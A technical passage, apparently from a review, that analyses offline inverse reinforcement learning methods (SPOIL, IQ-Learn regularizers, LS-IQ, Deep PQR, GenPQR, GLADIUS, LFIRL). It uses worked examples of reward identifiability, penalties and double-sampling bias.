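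The formula for L contains no next state, and SPOIL can run on state-action pairs alone. The dynamics matter only through the assumption about which Q-functions are possible. The guarantee covers the policy's return, not the reward. Putting Q_k into the inverse Bellman equation would not recover the expert's reward either, because Q_k is the function that makes the current policy look worst compared with the expert, not an estimate of the expert's action-values.

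The paper illustrates the difference with an example that has one state and five actions, whose single feature takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The true reward is an unknown multiple of the feature, but the expert chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of the *squared* feature, so it picks each extreme action about 47% of the time. The expert's average feature is zero, and a policy that always takes the middle action has the same average, and hence the same return, whatever the multiple is. SPOIL would accept that policy, although it is nothing like the expert's. An analyst who assumed a Boltzmann-rational expert would conclude that the extreme actions are worth 4 more than the middle one, which is wrong for every possible multiple.

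Moulin and colleagues use this example to show that existing error bounds for behavioural cloning can be large when the policy class doesn't contain the expert. Cloning can still match the expert's return here, because the best-fitting policy whose log-odds are linear in the feature is the uniform one, which also has an average feature of zero. The paper leaves open whether better bounds for cloning could use this fact.

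### How did SPOIL perform?

The first experiment used a randomly generated problem with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only seven features. One expert was a soft-optimal policy described by seven numbers, and the other was a three-layer neural network trained to imitate the first. SPOIL did well with both experts. Behavioural cloning did much worse with the neural-network expert, even though its policy class contained that expert.

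This supports the claim that the amount of data SPOIL needs depends on the environment and not on the complexity of the expert's policy. But Moulin and colleagues trained the cloned policy until it gave almost every recorded action a probability near 1. For an expert that chooses at random among 1,000 actions, this means the network memorized the data. Stopping earlier might have given a stronger baseline. They also acknowledge that the experiment favours SPOIL because the environment is simpler than the policy class, and that cloning should do better when the policy class is the simpler of the two.

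They then tested a neural-network version on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, using the expert data from the IQ-Learn code and the same subsampling. Over 10 seeds, SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn and better than behavioural cloning and P²IL, an earlier imitation method. The comparison used each algorithm's best policy from training, and identifying that policy requires measuring returns in the environment.

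The neural-network version also departs from the theorem by replacing the search for the worst Q with a single gradient step. Moulin and colleagues think their guarantee is unlikely to hold with such a step. In these tests, SPOIL and IQ-Learn used the same kind of policy update and differed only in how they trained Q. The results therefore suggest that SPOIL's simpler loss, which has no reward penalty and uses no next states, is enough to match IQ-Learn's returns on these three tasks.

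## Why are regularizers needed offline, and what does each one do?

Without its penalty, IQ-Learn's offline loss is the behavioural-cloning loss, −E[Q(s,a) − V(s)]. Adding a constant to every Q-value in a state doesn't change this loss, so training may stop at any reward in the shaping family, depending on the network's initialization. The loss also has no minimum if each recorded state appears with only one action, which is usually the case with continuous states because hardly any state occurs twice. With two available actions, a Q-gap of 5 gives a loss of 0.0067 and a gap of 10 gives 0.00005, so training keeps widening the gap.

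A regularizer is an extra penalty or constraint that rules out some of these solutions. It determines the reward wherever the demonstrations are not enough to do so.

### How does the chi-squared penalty choose a reward?

Suppose that we hold the expert's policy fixed in the two-state example. Then Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s), and only V(A) and V(B) are free. The implied rewards are

- V(B) − 0.313 for x and V(B) − 1.313 for y;
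- V(A) − 0.788 for "stop" and V(A) − 0.606 − 0.9 V(B) for "go".

The chi-squared penalty sets V(A) and V(B) to minimize the average squared reward. Each episode visits A once and B 0.545 times on average. With these weights, V(A) = 0.925 and V(B) = 0.480, which gives rewards of 0.17 for x, −0.83 for y, 0.14 for "stop" and −0.11 for "go". The true rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The gap between x and y is correct, as it is for every reward in the shaping family, but the gap between "stop" and "go" is 0.25 instead of 1.

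Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the penalty forces the average reward in each state, under the expert's choices, to equal γ times the average reward of the actions that led there. The start of an episode counts as an action with reward 0. The average is therefore 0 in A and 0.9 × (−0.11) = −0.10 in B. There is no obvious reason for anyone's preferences to obey this rule.

The rule also makes the reward depend on where the recordings start. If we add one episode that starts in B for every episode that starts in A, the reward for x rises from 0.17 to 0.23 and the gap between "stop" and "go" grows from 0.25 to 0.30, even though the expert and the true reward haven't changed.

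A weaker penalty would not help, because α has no effect on which reward in the family is chosen. All of these rewards give the same likelihood, so even a tiny penalty determines the choice.

### What does the penalty do to the policy?

In full training the policy can change too, and the penalty pulls it towards the policy that is soft-optimal when all rewards are zero. At α = 1, the trained policy picks x 66.6% of the time instead of 73.1%, and "go" 56.9% of the time instead of 54.5%. The rewards shrink to 0.11 for x, −0.58 for y, 0.10 for "stop" and −0.09 for "go". As α approaches zero, the rewards vanish and only the entropy bonus matters. The policy then picks x half the time and "go" 65% of the time, because B offers a further choice.

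The temperature changes the strength of this pull. At temperature τ, the soft value is τ log Σ exp(Q/τ). If we divide the loss by τ and measure values and rewards in units of τ, the cloning term looks the same as before and the penalty becomes

(τ/4α) E[(r/τ)²].

A temperature of 0.01 with α = 1 therefore distorts the policy as little as α = 100 would at a temperature of 1. Garg and colleagues used temperatures of 0.01 and 0.001 offline, so for a given α their loss was much closer to plain cloning than the formula at temperature 1 suggests. The selected rewards shrink with the temperature, to about 0.0017 for x and −0.0083 for y at 0.01. (Anyone who copies a value of α should also check which formula it belongs to. One table in the IQ-Learn paper writes the penalty as αr², where a larger α means a stronger penalty.)

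The chi-squared penalty does not stop the Q-gaps from growing when the demonstrations show only one action per state. It applies only to recorded actions, so a Q-function can give every recorded action a value of 0 and every other action a value of −M, for some large M. The soft values and the implied rewards of all recorded transitions are then close to 0, which makes both the penalty and the cloning loss close to 0. Neither term can be negative, so their total cannot fall below 0, and increasing M always brings it slightly closer to 0.

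With a flexible enough network, the offline loss therefore favours a reward of 0 for everything the expert did and a very large penalty for everything else, whatever the value of α. Any informative differences a trained network shows between recorded transitions come from its limited flexibility or from stopping training early.

### Why does one next state bias the penalty?

The double-sampling bias in the offline loss follows from an identity that holds for any random quantity X: E[X²] = (E[X])² + Var(X). Taking X = Q(s,a) − γV(s′), where only s′ is random, gives

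E[(Q(s,a) − γV(s′))²] = (Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)])² + γ² Var[V(s′)].

The last term is the bias. Kang proves the same identity for the soft Bellman error and points out that more data do not remove the bias, because the sample average converges to a quantity that includes it. The bias also depends on Q, so minimizing the loss makes V more similar across the states an action might lead to.

In the version of the example where "go" reaches B only half the time, the residuals are −0.591 and 0.591, so the sampled penalty for "go" is 0.349 even though its true reward is 0. With the expert's policy held fixed, the exact penalty would give V(B) = 0.29. The sampled penalty gives 0.22, which is closer to the other outcome's value of 0 and further from the true V(B) of 1.313.

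Sampling two independent next states for the same state-action pair would remove the bias, because the product of their residuals averages to the square of the expected residual. Repeated visits in a small tabular dataset can supply these samples, but a log of continuous states can't. Kang also develops a minimax correction for the variance term.

People usually add a target network to stabilize training, but it also avoids this bias. The target network is a slowly updated copy of the Q-network that computes V(s′), so the penalty adjusts only Q(s,a). The gradient is then proportional to the residual instead of its square, so one sampled next state gives the right gradient on average.

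Using a target network also changes the reward that the penalty selects. Training no longer adjusts V(s′) to fit the preceding state, so it settles where the rewards in each state average zero under the expert's choices. In the original example, this gives 0.27 for x, −0.73 for y, 0.19 for "stop" and −0.16 for "go". Each number is the action's advantage over the expert's average behaviour, just as the minimum-norm solution in deep inverse Q-learning was an advantage over random behaviour. Garg and colleagues left target networks out of their offline runs after comparing returns and training speed, neither of which would show whether training had selected a different reward that fit the same policy.

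### Would a sparse reward be a better assumption?

Seven years before IQ-Learn, Piot and colleagues penalized the absolute value of the implied reward in their reward-regularized classifier. *RIZE* (2025), a paper on regularization for imitation learning, credits that work with representing rewards implicitly through Q-functions. A squared penalty has little effect on very small rewards, so it spreads the reward over many transitions. An absolute penalty shrinks small rewards as strongly as large ones and tends to set many of them exactly to zero, which amounts to assuming that rewards are sparse.

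In Piot and colleagues' classifier, the penalty also limits the scale of the scores, which ranking alone does not determine. To compare the two penalties, we can apply the absolute-value penalty to the soft expert in the two-state example, again with the policy fixed and the same visit counts.

| Rule that selects the reward | x | y | stop | go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
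| Squared penalty | 0.17 | −0.83 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| Squared penalty, target network for V(s′) | 0.27 | −0.73 | 0.19 | −0.16 |
| Absolute penalty | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The absolute penalty sets the rewards of x and "go" to zero. These are the actions the expert takes most often in B and A respectively, and the penalty makes them anchor actions. Each state has one free constant, which the penalty typically uses to make one reward zero. An economist would choose an anchor because there was some reason to think its reward was zero, whereas here the anchor depends on how often the expert took each action.

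In the example, the true reward and the wrongly selected one are equally sparse, with two zeros out of four, but the selected one has a lower penalty because its nonzero rewards are smaller on average. The sparsity penalty helps more when few transitions have a reward and the expert passes through many that don't, as in a maze with a single goal. Random transitions also distort the penalty. In the version of the example with the unreliable road, the absolute value of the true reward for "go" is 0, but its one-sample estimate averages 0.591.

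Garg and colleagues call the 2014 method regularized behavioural cloning and describe it as a special case of their framework. They left it out of their offline baselines, so their results don't show whether a sparse penalty would have done better or worse than a squared one.

### Bounded rewards, smooth rewards and other divergences

Each regularizer in IQ-Learn corresponds to a way of measuring how far the learner's occupancy measure ρ is from the expert's, ρE. For the chi-squared penalty, the part of the max-min objective that involves the reward of one state-action pair is

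ρE (r − r²/4α) − ρ r.

This is largest at r = 2α(1 − ρ/ρE). Substituting that reward and summing over state-action pairs gives α Σ (ρE − ρ)²/ρE, which is α times the chi-squared divergence that gives the penalty its name.

By the formula for r, the recovered reward is proportional to the learner's remaining error. It is positive for pairs the learner visits less often than the expert and negative for pairs the learner visits more often. At α = 1 in the example, the trained policy stops with probability 0.4314 and the expert with probability 0.4546, so the reward for "stop" is 2 × (1 − 0.4314/0.4546) ≈ 0.10, as found above. If the learner matched the expert exactly at a finite α, every reward would be zero.

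Garg and colleagues also consider two regularizers that limit the reward without penalizing any reward within the limit. Limiting the reward's size corresponds to the total variation distance, and limiting how quickly it can change between nearby inputs (a Lipschitz constraint) corresponds to the Wasserstein-1 distance. Both limits narrow the set of possible rewards, but neither determines a single one. Two rewards that differ by shaping and both satisfy the limit have exactly the same loss, so the choice between them is still arbitrary.

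Bounding the Q-values also limits the implied rewards only loosely. If rewards are at most R in size, Q-values cannot exceed (R + log A)/(1 − γ), where A is the number of actions, and Garg and colleagues enforce this by passing the network's output through a tanh function. But Q-values within this bound can still imply rewards far larger than R. With R = 0.5, two actions and γ = 0.99, the bound on Q is 119, which allows implied rewards of more than 200. The bound does keep the gaps between Q-values finite when the demonstrations contain only one action per state, but a gap of 200 is no more informative about preferences than an infinite one.

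To impose the Lipschitz constraint, Garg and colleagues add a gradient penalty, a technique from training generative adversarial networks. The penalty makes the reward similar in similar states, which is often reasonable for physical systems. With discrete actions, however, it does not link the reward of an action the expert took to the reward of one the expert avoided. Garg and colleagues found the Wasserstein and chi-squared versions more effective than total variation. The Wasserstein version was harder to stabilize on complex tasks, and they suggest combining it with the chi-squared penalty.

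They also compared several divergences offline on LunarLander, using one expert trajectory and 10 random seeds. Each divergence replaces r²/4α with another penalty g(r) = r − φ(r). The table lists each penalty and the reward that minimizes it, found by setting g′(r) = 0.

| Divergence | Penalty on a recorded reward r | Smallest at | Returns on LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared (α = 1) | r²/4 | 0 | similar to the next two |
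| Squared Hellinger | r²/(1 + r) | 0 | similar |
| Jensen–Shannon | r − log(2 − e^(−r)) | 0 | similar |
| Reverse KL, original form | r + e^(−(r + 1)) | −1 | noticeably worse |
| Reverse KL, modified form | r + e^(−r) | 0 | better than the original form |

Garg and colleagues suspected a problem with the set of Q-functions that the original KL form makes optimal, and the third column may show what it is. The original form pulls every recorded reward towards −1. In a task that never ends, this would only shift all the values by a constant. But a landing ends the episode and the value afterwards is 0, so a reward of −1 per step makes short episodes look better than long ones, and the network has to learn how much time remains from every state. The modified form has the same shape but pulls rewards towards 0.

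All of these penalties are curved, so they all have a version of the double-sampling bias. The ablation measured returns on one task, which is a reasonable test of imitation but can't show which divergence selects a more accurate reward.

### LS-IQ and the learner's own mistakes

The optimal reward, r = 2α(1 − ρ/ρE), has no lower bound, and it is minus infinity at any state-action pair that the learner visits but the expert never does. Garg and colleagues encountered instability in continuous control and addressed it by penalizing rewards on the learner's transitions as well as the expert's. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the effect of this change.

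With equal weight on the two sources and a penalty coefficient c, the terms that involve the reward are

E_ρE[r] − E_ρπ[r] − (c/2) E_ρE[r²] − (c/2) E_ρπ[r²].

Completing the squares turns this, up to a constant, into

−(c/2) { E_ρE[(r − 1/c)²] + E_ρπ[(r + 1/c)²] }.

The method fits a reward of 1/c to the expert's transitions and −1/c to the learner's. Where both visit the same state-action pair, the best fit is (1/c)(ρE − ρπ)/(ρE + ρπ), which lies between −1/c and 1/c, so rewards can't become infinite. However, the reward is then essentially a label for whether a transition looks more like the expert's behaviour or the learner's.

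It also changes which reward the policy is optimal for. The penalty now depends on where the learner goes, so the best policy is soft-optimal for r + (c/2)r² instead of r. Al-Hafez and colleagues correct the policy update with an additional network, which made little difference to performance. The mismatch still matters to anyone who wants to interpret r as the expert's reward.

LS-IQ's second correction concerns absorbing states, where an episode ends. IQ-Learn sets the value after the end to zero. But if the learner's ordinary steps earn about −1 each, with γ = 0.99, wandering for a long time gives a return as low as −100, while entering a state that ends the episode gives about −1, so the learner does better by failing early. LS-IQ treats the absorbing state as if it kept giving the same reward forever, so its value is (1/c)/(1 − γ) in the expert's data and −(1/c)/(1 − γ) in the learner's.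 In a toy task where a red area ends the episode and the expert never enters it, the IQ-Learn agent did not reach the goal consistently, while the agent with the corrected values did.

On locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, LS-IQ did as well as or better than the baselines, which included IQ-Learn and GAIL. Using a fixed target for the expert's Q-values helped most. If the expert earns a reward of 1/c at every step forever, each of its actions has a Q-value of 1/(c(1 − γ)), and LS-IQ trains directly towards that number. Al-Hafez and colleagues say that they can justify this step only intuitively and that it biases the objective. The fixed target also makes reward recovery worse, because equal Q-values along the expert's path imply the same reward, 1/c, for everything the expert did, which removes the differences that a reward is supposed to measure.

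Little of this carries over to a fixed set of demonstrations. Without the learner's transitions, only the expert's half of the loss remains. A constant Q-function of 1/(c(1 − γ)) minimizes that half, even though it doesn't distinguish between actions. LS-IQ also clips the target values to the range that its rewards allow. This doesn't require access to the environment, but the range is wide, running from −100 to 100 when c = 1 and γ = 0.99.

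The correction for absorbing states is less urgent offline. The offline chi-squared penalty pulls rewards on the recorded transitions towards 0, and a state whose reward is always 0 has a value of 0, so the usual convention of giving absorbing states a value of 0 is consistent with the penalty. That convention may not match the expert's preferences, however. Death and discharge both end a patient's hospital record, and giving both a value of 0 is a substantive assumption about the reward.

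### Does being conservative about unseen actions help?

In its log-sum-exp form, the penalty that conservative Q-learning puts on unseen actions is

E[log Σ_a exp Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_data)],

where a_data is the recorded action. This is the behavioural-cloning loss again. Adding it to IQ-Learn's offline loss on the same demonstrations only gives more weight to the likelihood, which is equivalent to raising α. It therefore cures neither failure of the unpenalized loss.

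*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) includes the conservative penalty in a method that uses separate networks for the reward and the Q-function and alternates between two steps.

1. Hold the reward fixed and train Q to satisfy the soft Bellman equation for it, with the conservative penalty added.
2. Hold Q fixed and update the reward.

The plan for the second step was to choose the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely. But the likelihood depends on the reward only through Q, and Q is fixed during this step, so the gradient is zero. Park instead fits the reward by least squares to

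Q(s,a) − γ log Σ_a′ exp Q(s′,a′)

and calls this target a soft advantage. The name is misleading. The soft advantage is Q(s,a) − V(s), which equals log π(a|s) and subtracts the value of the *current* state. Park's target subtracts the discounted value of the *next* state, so it is the one-sample form of the inverse Bellman equation. For "go" in the example with the true Q-values, the target is 0, which is the true reward, while the soft advantage is −0.606.

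The regression also avoids the double-sampling bias. Least squares with random targets estimates their mean, here Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]. The variance of V(s′) still adds to the loss, but Q is fixed during this step, so the variance is a constant and does not affect the fitted reward. Given enough data and a flexible reward network, BiCQL-ML therefore recovers the implied reward of its current Q-function at the pairs it trains on.

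That Q-function may not be the expert's. If Q reproduces the action frequencies in the data and the reward network fits the implied reward exactly, the Bellman error is zero and the conservative penalty is at its minimum, so neither step changes anything. In the two-state example, the algorithm can therefore stop at the correct Q-values, but it can also stop when both values in B are too high by 1, which changes the reward for "go" from 0 to −0.9.

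Park proves convergence to a unique solution, but the proof assumes that a round of updates always brings two different rewards closer together. This assumption fails for any two rewards that the updates leave unchanged, so the theorem applies only if the reward network can represent at most one such reward. Park's proof that the expert is optimal under the learned reward assumes that the model gives the expert's action a probability of 1, which no finite Q-function can produce.

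Park allows a larger dataset that contains other transitions as well as the expert's demonstrations. The conservative penalty then raises the values of all recorded actions, including those of non-experts, and the second step no longer includes the likelihood term that would have favoured the expert. Park's equation fits the reward on the whole dataset, while the pseudocode fits it only on the expert's part, but in both cases the regression only reproduces the rewards that Q already implies. If the other transitions come from poor drivers, neither step trains Q to assign higher values to the expert's driving than to theirs.

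## Can the reward be recovered in stages by classification and regression?

The form of a penalty implicitly determines which reward is selected, and the result can change with the visit counts, the starting states or the use of a target network. An analyst can instead choose the normalization at the outset, for example by setting the reward of a certain action to zero. Only one reward then fits the expert's policy, and it can be estimated by using a classifier for the log-probabilities of the actions and regressions on the recorded next states for the missing state values.

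### Policy, then Q, then reward

*Deep PQR* (2020) uses neural networks for the anchor-action calculation, estimating the policy (P), then the Q-function (Q), then the reward (R). It assumes that we know the reward g(s) of an anchor action a₀ in every state.

The first stage estimates the expert's policy. The second estimates the anchor's Q-values, Q₀(s) = Q(s,a₀). By the Boltzmann rule, the soft value of any state is Q₀(s) − log π(a₀|s), so the soft Bellman equation for the anchor involves no other action:

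Q₀(s) = g(s) + γ E[Q₀(s′) − log π(a₀|s′) | s, a₀].

Fitted iteration solves this equation in rounds, starting from a guess for Q₀, such as zero. For each recorded transition in which the expert took the anchor, the current guess is used to compute the right-hand side at the observed next state. Regressing these values on s gives the next guess. The targets stay fixed within each round, so having only one next state per visit causes no double-sampling bias.

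In the third stage, the log-odds give the Q-values of the other actions:

Q(s,a) = Q₀(s) + log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s).

A last regression, now on the transitions of every action, turns these Q-values into rewards through the inverse Bellman equation.

In the two-state example, with "go" and y as anchors, these stages return the same Q-values and rewards as the direct calculation. No step requires choosing a penalty weight.

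The second stage is the weak point because it can use only the transitions in which the expert took the anchor action. If the expert took it in 2% of the steps, a dataset of 10,000 transitions leaves 200 for estimating the function on which every reward depends.

*Deep PQR* bounds the error of each round by the network's generalization error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n for targets that the network learns easily. The proof drops the distance between the regression targets and their expected values as a smaller-order term, which is safe if each target averages over many next states. If each target uses a single random next state, the distance doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, although least squares still finds the right mean.

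### One classifier and a few regressions

Van der Laan and colleagues extend this approach to their general normalization, in which the average reward in each state under chosen weights μ(a|s) equals a chosen number g(s). They call the method GenPQR. It solves for an auxiliary function, written W here to keep it apart from the expert's Q-function:

W(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Σ_a′ μ(a′|s′) W(s′,a′)].

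This is the ordinary Bellman equation, with no log-sum-exp, for an agent that follows μ and receives the reward log π(a|s) − g(s) at each step. Evaluating a fixed policy from recorded data is a standard problem in offline reinforcement learning, so existing software can solve the equation.

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
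2. Set W to zero everywhere.
3. For each transition (s, a, s′), compute log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ_a′ μ(a′|s′) W(s′,a′) with the current W.
4. Regress these numbers on (s,a) to get a new W, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for K rounds.
5. Return r(s,a) = W(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) W(s,b) + g(s).

Step 5 works because the μ-average of W in a state is the negative of the soft value V(s) that the normalization selects. The equation for W therefore becomes W(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) − γ E[V(s′)], and step 5 returns log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]. This is the log-probability reward shaped by this V.

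With equal weights and g = 0 in the two-state example, W is −0.313 for x and −1.313 for y, which average −0.813. For "go", W is −0.606 − 0.9 × 0.813 = −1.338, and for "stop" it is −0.788. Subtracting the average W in A from each gives rewards of 0.275 for "stop" and −0.275 for "go". Deep inverse Q-learning gives the same rewards, but here the analyst chose the normalization.

### How few regressions are enough?

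Each round reduces the remaining error in W to at most γ times its previous size. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore recommend a number of rounds proportional to log n, where n is the number of transitions. The constant also matters, since reducing the initial error by a factor of 100 takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

In their simulations with γ = 0.9, the neural-network version ran for only eight rounds. The contraction argument guarantees only that at most 43% of the initial error remains by then. But the reward depends on differences between the W-values in a state, and those differences can converge much sooner. If each regression is exact, the error remaining at (s,a) after K rounds is γ^K times the average initial error at the states an agent would reach by taking a and then following μ. If those states are much the same whatever the agent does first, the errors are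 nearly equal across actions, and the subtraction in step 5 removes most of them. Eight rounds may therefore be enough where the agent's state soon stops depending on where it started, but too few in a maze, where that dependence can last longer.

GenPQR fits W to all the transitions, which van der Laan and colleagues present as its advantage over Deep PQR when the anchor is rare. In a quick pilot study, they raised the number of actions from 5 to 40 without enlarging the dataset. Anchor transitions fell from about 6,400 to 800, and Deep PQR's error rose sharply while GenPQR's was much more stable.

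This advantage must come from function approximation, because the equations alone don't explain it. When μ puts all its weight on the anchor, the equation for W(s,a₀) contains only W(s′,a₀), so with a table, only the anchor's transitions would affect those entries, exactly as in Deep PQR. A network can apply what it has learned about a state from other actions to the anchor. The network used in the simulations makes this easy because it splits W into a part for the state and a part for the action. If the anchor behaves unlike the other actions, what the network learned from them may be wrong for the anchor. Putting μ's weight on actions that the expert often takes avoids this problem, provided that the analyst knows their average reward.

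The method also works with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, with integrals replacing the sums and an estimated log-density replacing log π. But μ must then have a density too, so the theorem does not cover a single angle as the anchor. The analyst would instead have to know the average reward over a range of angles.

### How does an error in log π reach the reward?

Let δ(s,a) be the classifier's error in log π(a|s), and suppose that the regressions are exact. All the later steps are linear, so the error ΔV in the soft value satisfies

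ΔV(s) = −Σ_a μ(a|s) δ(s,a) + γ Σ_a μ(a|s) E[ΔV(s′) | s, a],

and the error in the reward is

δ(s,a) + ΔV(s) − γ E[ΔV(s′) | s, a].

The factor 1/(1 − γ) enters through ΔV, which accumulates the classifier's errors along the path that μ would take. If the classifier understates the anchor's log-probability by 0.01 in every state, V is too high by 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.99. But ΔV adds only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 to the reward's error, because the current and next values are both too high by 1 and the next value is discounted by 0.99.

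The error in the reward is much larger if the classifier's errors differ between regions. Suppose that the anchor always keeps the agent in its current region, north or south, and that the classifier understates the anchor's log-probability by 0.01 in the north and overstates it by 0.01 in the south. V is then 1 too high in the north and 1 too low in the south. For an action that moves the agent from north to south, the error in the reward is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, plus that action's own δ. An error of about 1% in the estimated probabilities therefore produces an error of about 2 in the reward, and the classifier's accuracy does not reveal it because the policy still looks almost perfect.

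The bound proved by van der Laan and colleagues allows for such cases. It has the form

reward error ≤ (1 + √C) × [error in evaluating W + (1 + γD/(1 − γ)) × error in log π].

The errors are root-mean-square averages over the expert's data. C is the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s), which is 100 for an anchor that the expert takes 1% of the time. D combines this ratio with the mismatch between the states in the data and those that μ would visit. The error in evaluating W has its own factor of 1/(1 − γ), because each round's regression error carries over into later rounds.

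Another large factor comes from the logarithm. Training a classifier controls the KL divergence between its probabilities and the expert's. The proof bounds the error in log π by the square root of this divergence times √2/p², where p is the smallest probability of any action. At p = 0.01, this factor is about 14,000. The worst case is surely too pessimistic for most datasets, but the logarithm is sensitive to rare actions. Estimating a probability of 0.001 as 0.002 hardly affects predictions but changes log π by 0.69. In their simulations, van der Laan and colleagues clipped the estimated probabilities to the range from 0.01 to 0.99 and rescaled them, which limits the errors but understates how strongly the expert avoids the rarest actions.

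If the classifier and the regression functions have a fixed number of parameters, the error shrinks as 1/√n, up to logarithms, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The proof uses half of the transitions for the classifier and divides the rest among the K regressions. With 10,000 transitions and 10 rounds, each regression would use only 500. The proof also assumes Bellman completeness, which means the regression class can represent the target of every round exactly. A later version of the bound replaces this assumption with an extra term for the approximation error, also multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

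### A likelihood and one known reward

Staged estimation has the drawback that the regressions cannot correct a mistake by the classifier. Kang and colleagues train the policy and the values together, with a loss that contains the anchor condition:

E[−log π_Q(a|s) + 1{a = a₀} (g(s) + γ E[V(s′)] − Q(s,a))²].

The indicator 1{a = a₀} equals 1 when the recorded action is the anchor and 0 otherwise. Like IQ-Learn's offline loss, this loss has a likelihood term and a squared term. But IQ-Learn pulls the reward of every recorded action towards zero, which distorts the policy, while this loss pulls only the anchor's reward, towards a value that the analyst claims to know. If that value is correct and the model of the expert is right, the true Q-function minimizes both terms at once, so with unlimited data their relative weight has no effect on the answer.

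Every Q-function that minimizes this loss also minimizes the behavioural-cloning loss, but the converse is false. Kang and colleagues conclude that imitation is strictly easier than recovering the reward, and they recommend cloning to anyone who wants only the policy.

The squared term contains an average over next states, so putting in a single s′ would bring back the double-sampling bias. Kang and colleagues remove it with an additional function ζ(s,a), trained to predict V(s′). At each anchor transition, the loss uses

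(g(s) + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s,a))².

If ζ equals the mean of V(s′), the subtracted part averages to γ² times the variance of V(s′), which is exactly the bias. Expanding the squares shows why one next state is enough. The terms in V(s′)² cancel, leaving

(g − Q)² + 2γV(s′)(g − Q + γζ) − γ²ζ².

This is linear in V(s′), so the average over single samples is correct.

In the version of the two-state example where "go" reaches B only half the time, the sampled squared error for "go" at the true Q-values was 0.349, although the exact error is zero. The mean of V(s′) is 0.657 and its variance is 0.431. Multiplying the variance by 0.81 gives 0.349, so the correction removes the bias completely.

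The training algorithm is called GLADIUS. It uses one network for Q and another for ζ, and alternates between them:

1. With Q fixed, take a gradient step that moves ζ(s,a) towards V(s′) on a batch of transitions.
2. With ζ fixed, take a gradient step on Q that reduces the likelihood loss plus the corrected anchor term.

The last step computes the reward as Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a). This formula needs ζ for every action, so GLADIUS trains ζ on the transitions of all actions, even though step 2 uses it only for anchors. When transitions are deterministic, V(s′) has no variance, so a single network is enough.

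The correction depends on ζ learning the average V(s′) for each state-action pair. With continuous states, each pair usually occurs only once, so a flexible enough network could memorize the single V(s′) that followed it. The subtracted term would then be zero and the bias would return in full. Held-out data can reveal this, because a network that has memorized its targets predicts V(s′) much worse on new transitions than on its training data.

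### When does GLADIUS find the right Q-function?

The loss isn't convex in Q, so gradient descent might stop at a poor solution. Kang and colleagues rule this out with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires a constant c > 0 such that

½ ‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ c (L(θ) − L*)

for all parameters θ, where L* is the lowest possible loss. Wherever the gradient is zero, the loss must then be at its minimum. The sum of two functions that satisfy the condition need not satisfy it, but they prove that the likelihood and anchor terms do so together.

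The proof requires that the network can represent the true Q-function, that the Q-values respond smoothly to the parameters, and that every change of parameters alters some Q-value by at least a minimum amount. Functions that are linear in known features meet these requirements with high probability given enough data. For neural networks, Kang and colleagues cite results for sufficiently deep and wide networks with smooth activations, within a ball that contains both the starting weights and the correct ones. The restriction to a ball matters because swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing the function, so a network never has just one correct setting overall.

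Under these conditions, the expected squared error in the parameters after T steps on N transitions is at most a constant divided by T (plus an offset), plus another constant divided by N. The condition also requires a minimum to exist, but a flexible network trained on one action per state still has none, because the anchor term does not stop the Q-gaps from growing.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) doesn't appear in this bound, but it can still amplify errors. If training leaves a Bellman error of e at the anchor, the recovered reward is the one we would get from an anchor reward that is wrong by e, and the error in V can reach e/(1 − γ).

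### Matching slopes when actions are continuous

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classifier with a diffusion policy, which generates an action by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To do so, the policy learns the score, ∇_a log π(a|s), which points in the direction in which the action becomes more probable.

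At temperature 1, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), apart from a constant when the reference policy is uniform. V does not depend on the action, so the score, which is the slope of log π(a|s) with respect to the action, equals the slope of Q. Adding up this slope along a path from one action to another gives the difference in their Q-values. A classifier's log-odds provide the same information for discrete actions. The LFIRL method runs each stage once and then freezes the result.

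1. Train the diffusion policy on the demonstrations.
2. Fit a Q-network whose slope in the action matches the score.
3. Fit a soft value network to these Q-values.
4. Fit an offset b(s) that adds a constant to all the Q-values in a state, and refit the soft values.
5. Regress Q(s,a) − γV(s′) on the state and action to get the reward.

Computing the soft value requires an integral over actions, which is usually too hard to evaluate. Step 3 instead minimizes the average of exp(z) − z − 1, where z = Q(s,a) − V(s) and the actions come from the reference policy. The derivative with respect to V is zero when the average of exp(z) is 1, which happens exactly when V is the logarithm of the average of exp(Q).

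Step 2 also contains a margin term, which pushes the Q-value of each recorded action above those of nearby actions. This conflicts with the Boltzmann model. An expert who is indifferent between two neighbouring steering angles has equal Q-values for both, but the margin term creates a peak at whichever angle was recorded. Chen and colleagues prove that step 2 finds the right Q-function, up to a constant in each state, but their proof assumes that the slopes match exactly, which the margin term can prevent.

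The offset in step 4 is the familiar free constant. Chen and colleagues set the Q-values of absorbing states, where an episode ends, to zero, but this leaves the constants in all other states undetermined. In the two-state example, the value after the end is already zero, and V(A) and V(B) are still free. A squared penalty on the implied reward, together with an optional penalty on b², sets the remaining constants. LFIRL therefore uses a penalty to select the reward, unlike the other methods in this section. With the policy frozen and only expert transitions in the penalty, it would select the same reward in the example as IQ-Learn did with its chi-squared penalty. It also has the same double-sampling bias when transitions are random.

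LFIRL also needs a second dataset, recorded while a reference policy chose the actions, for example uniformly at random. Training involves no further interaction, but someone must already have let the robot or car act on random commands. The method is fast, taking 0.43 hours to train on the smallest maze, including the diffusion policy, compared with 1.38 hours for the fastest baseline. Chen and colleagues attribute this speed to not having to retrain a policy each time the reward changes.

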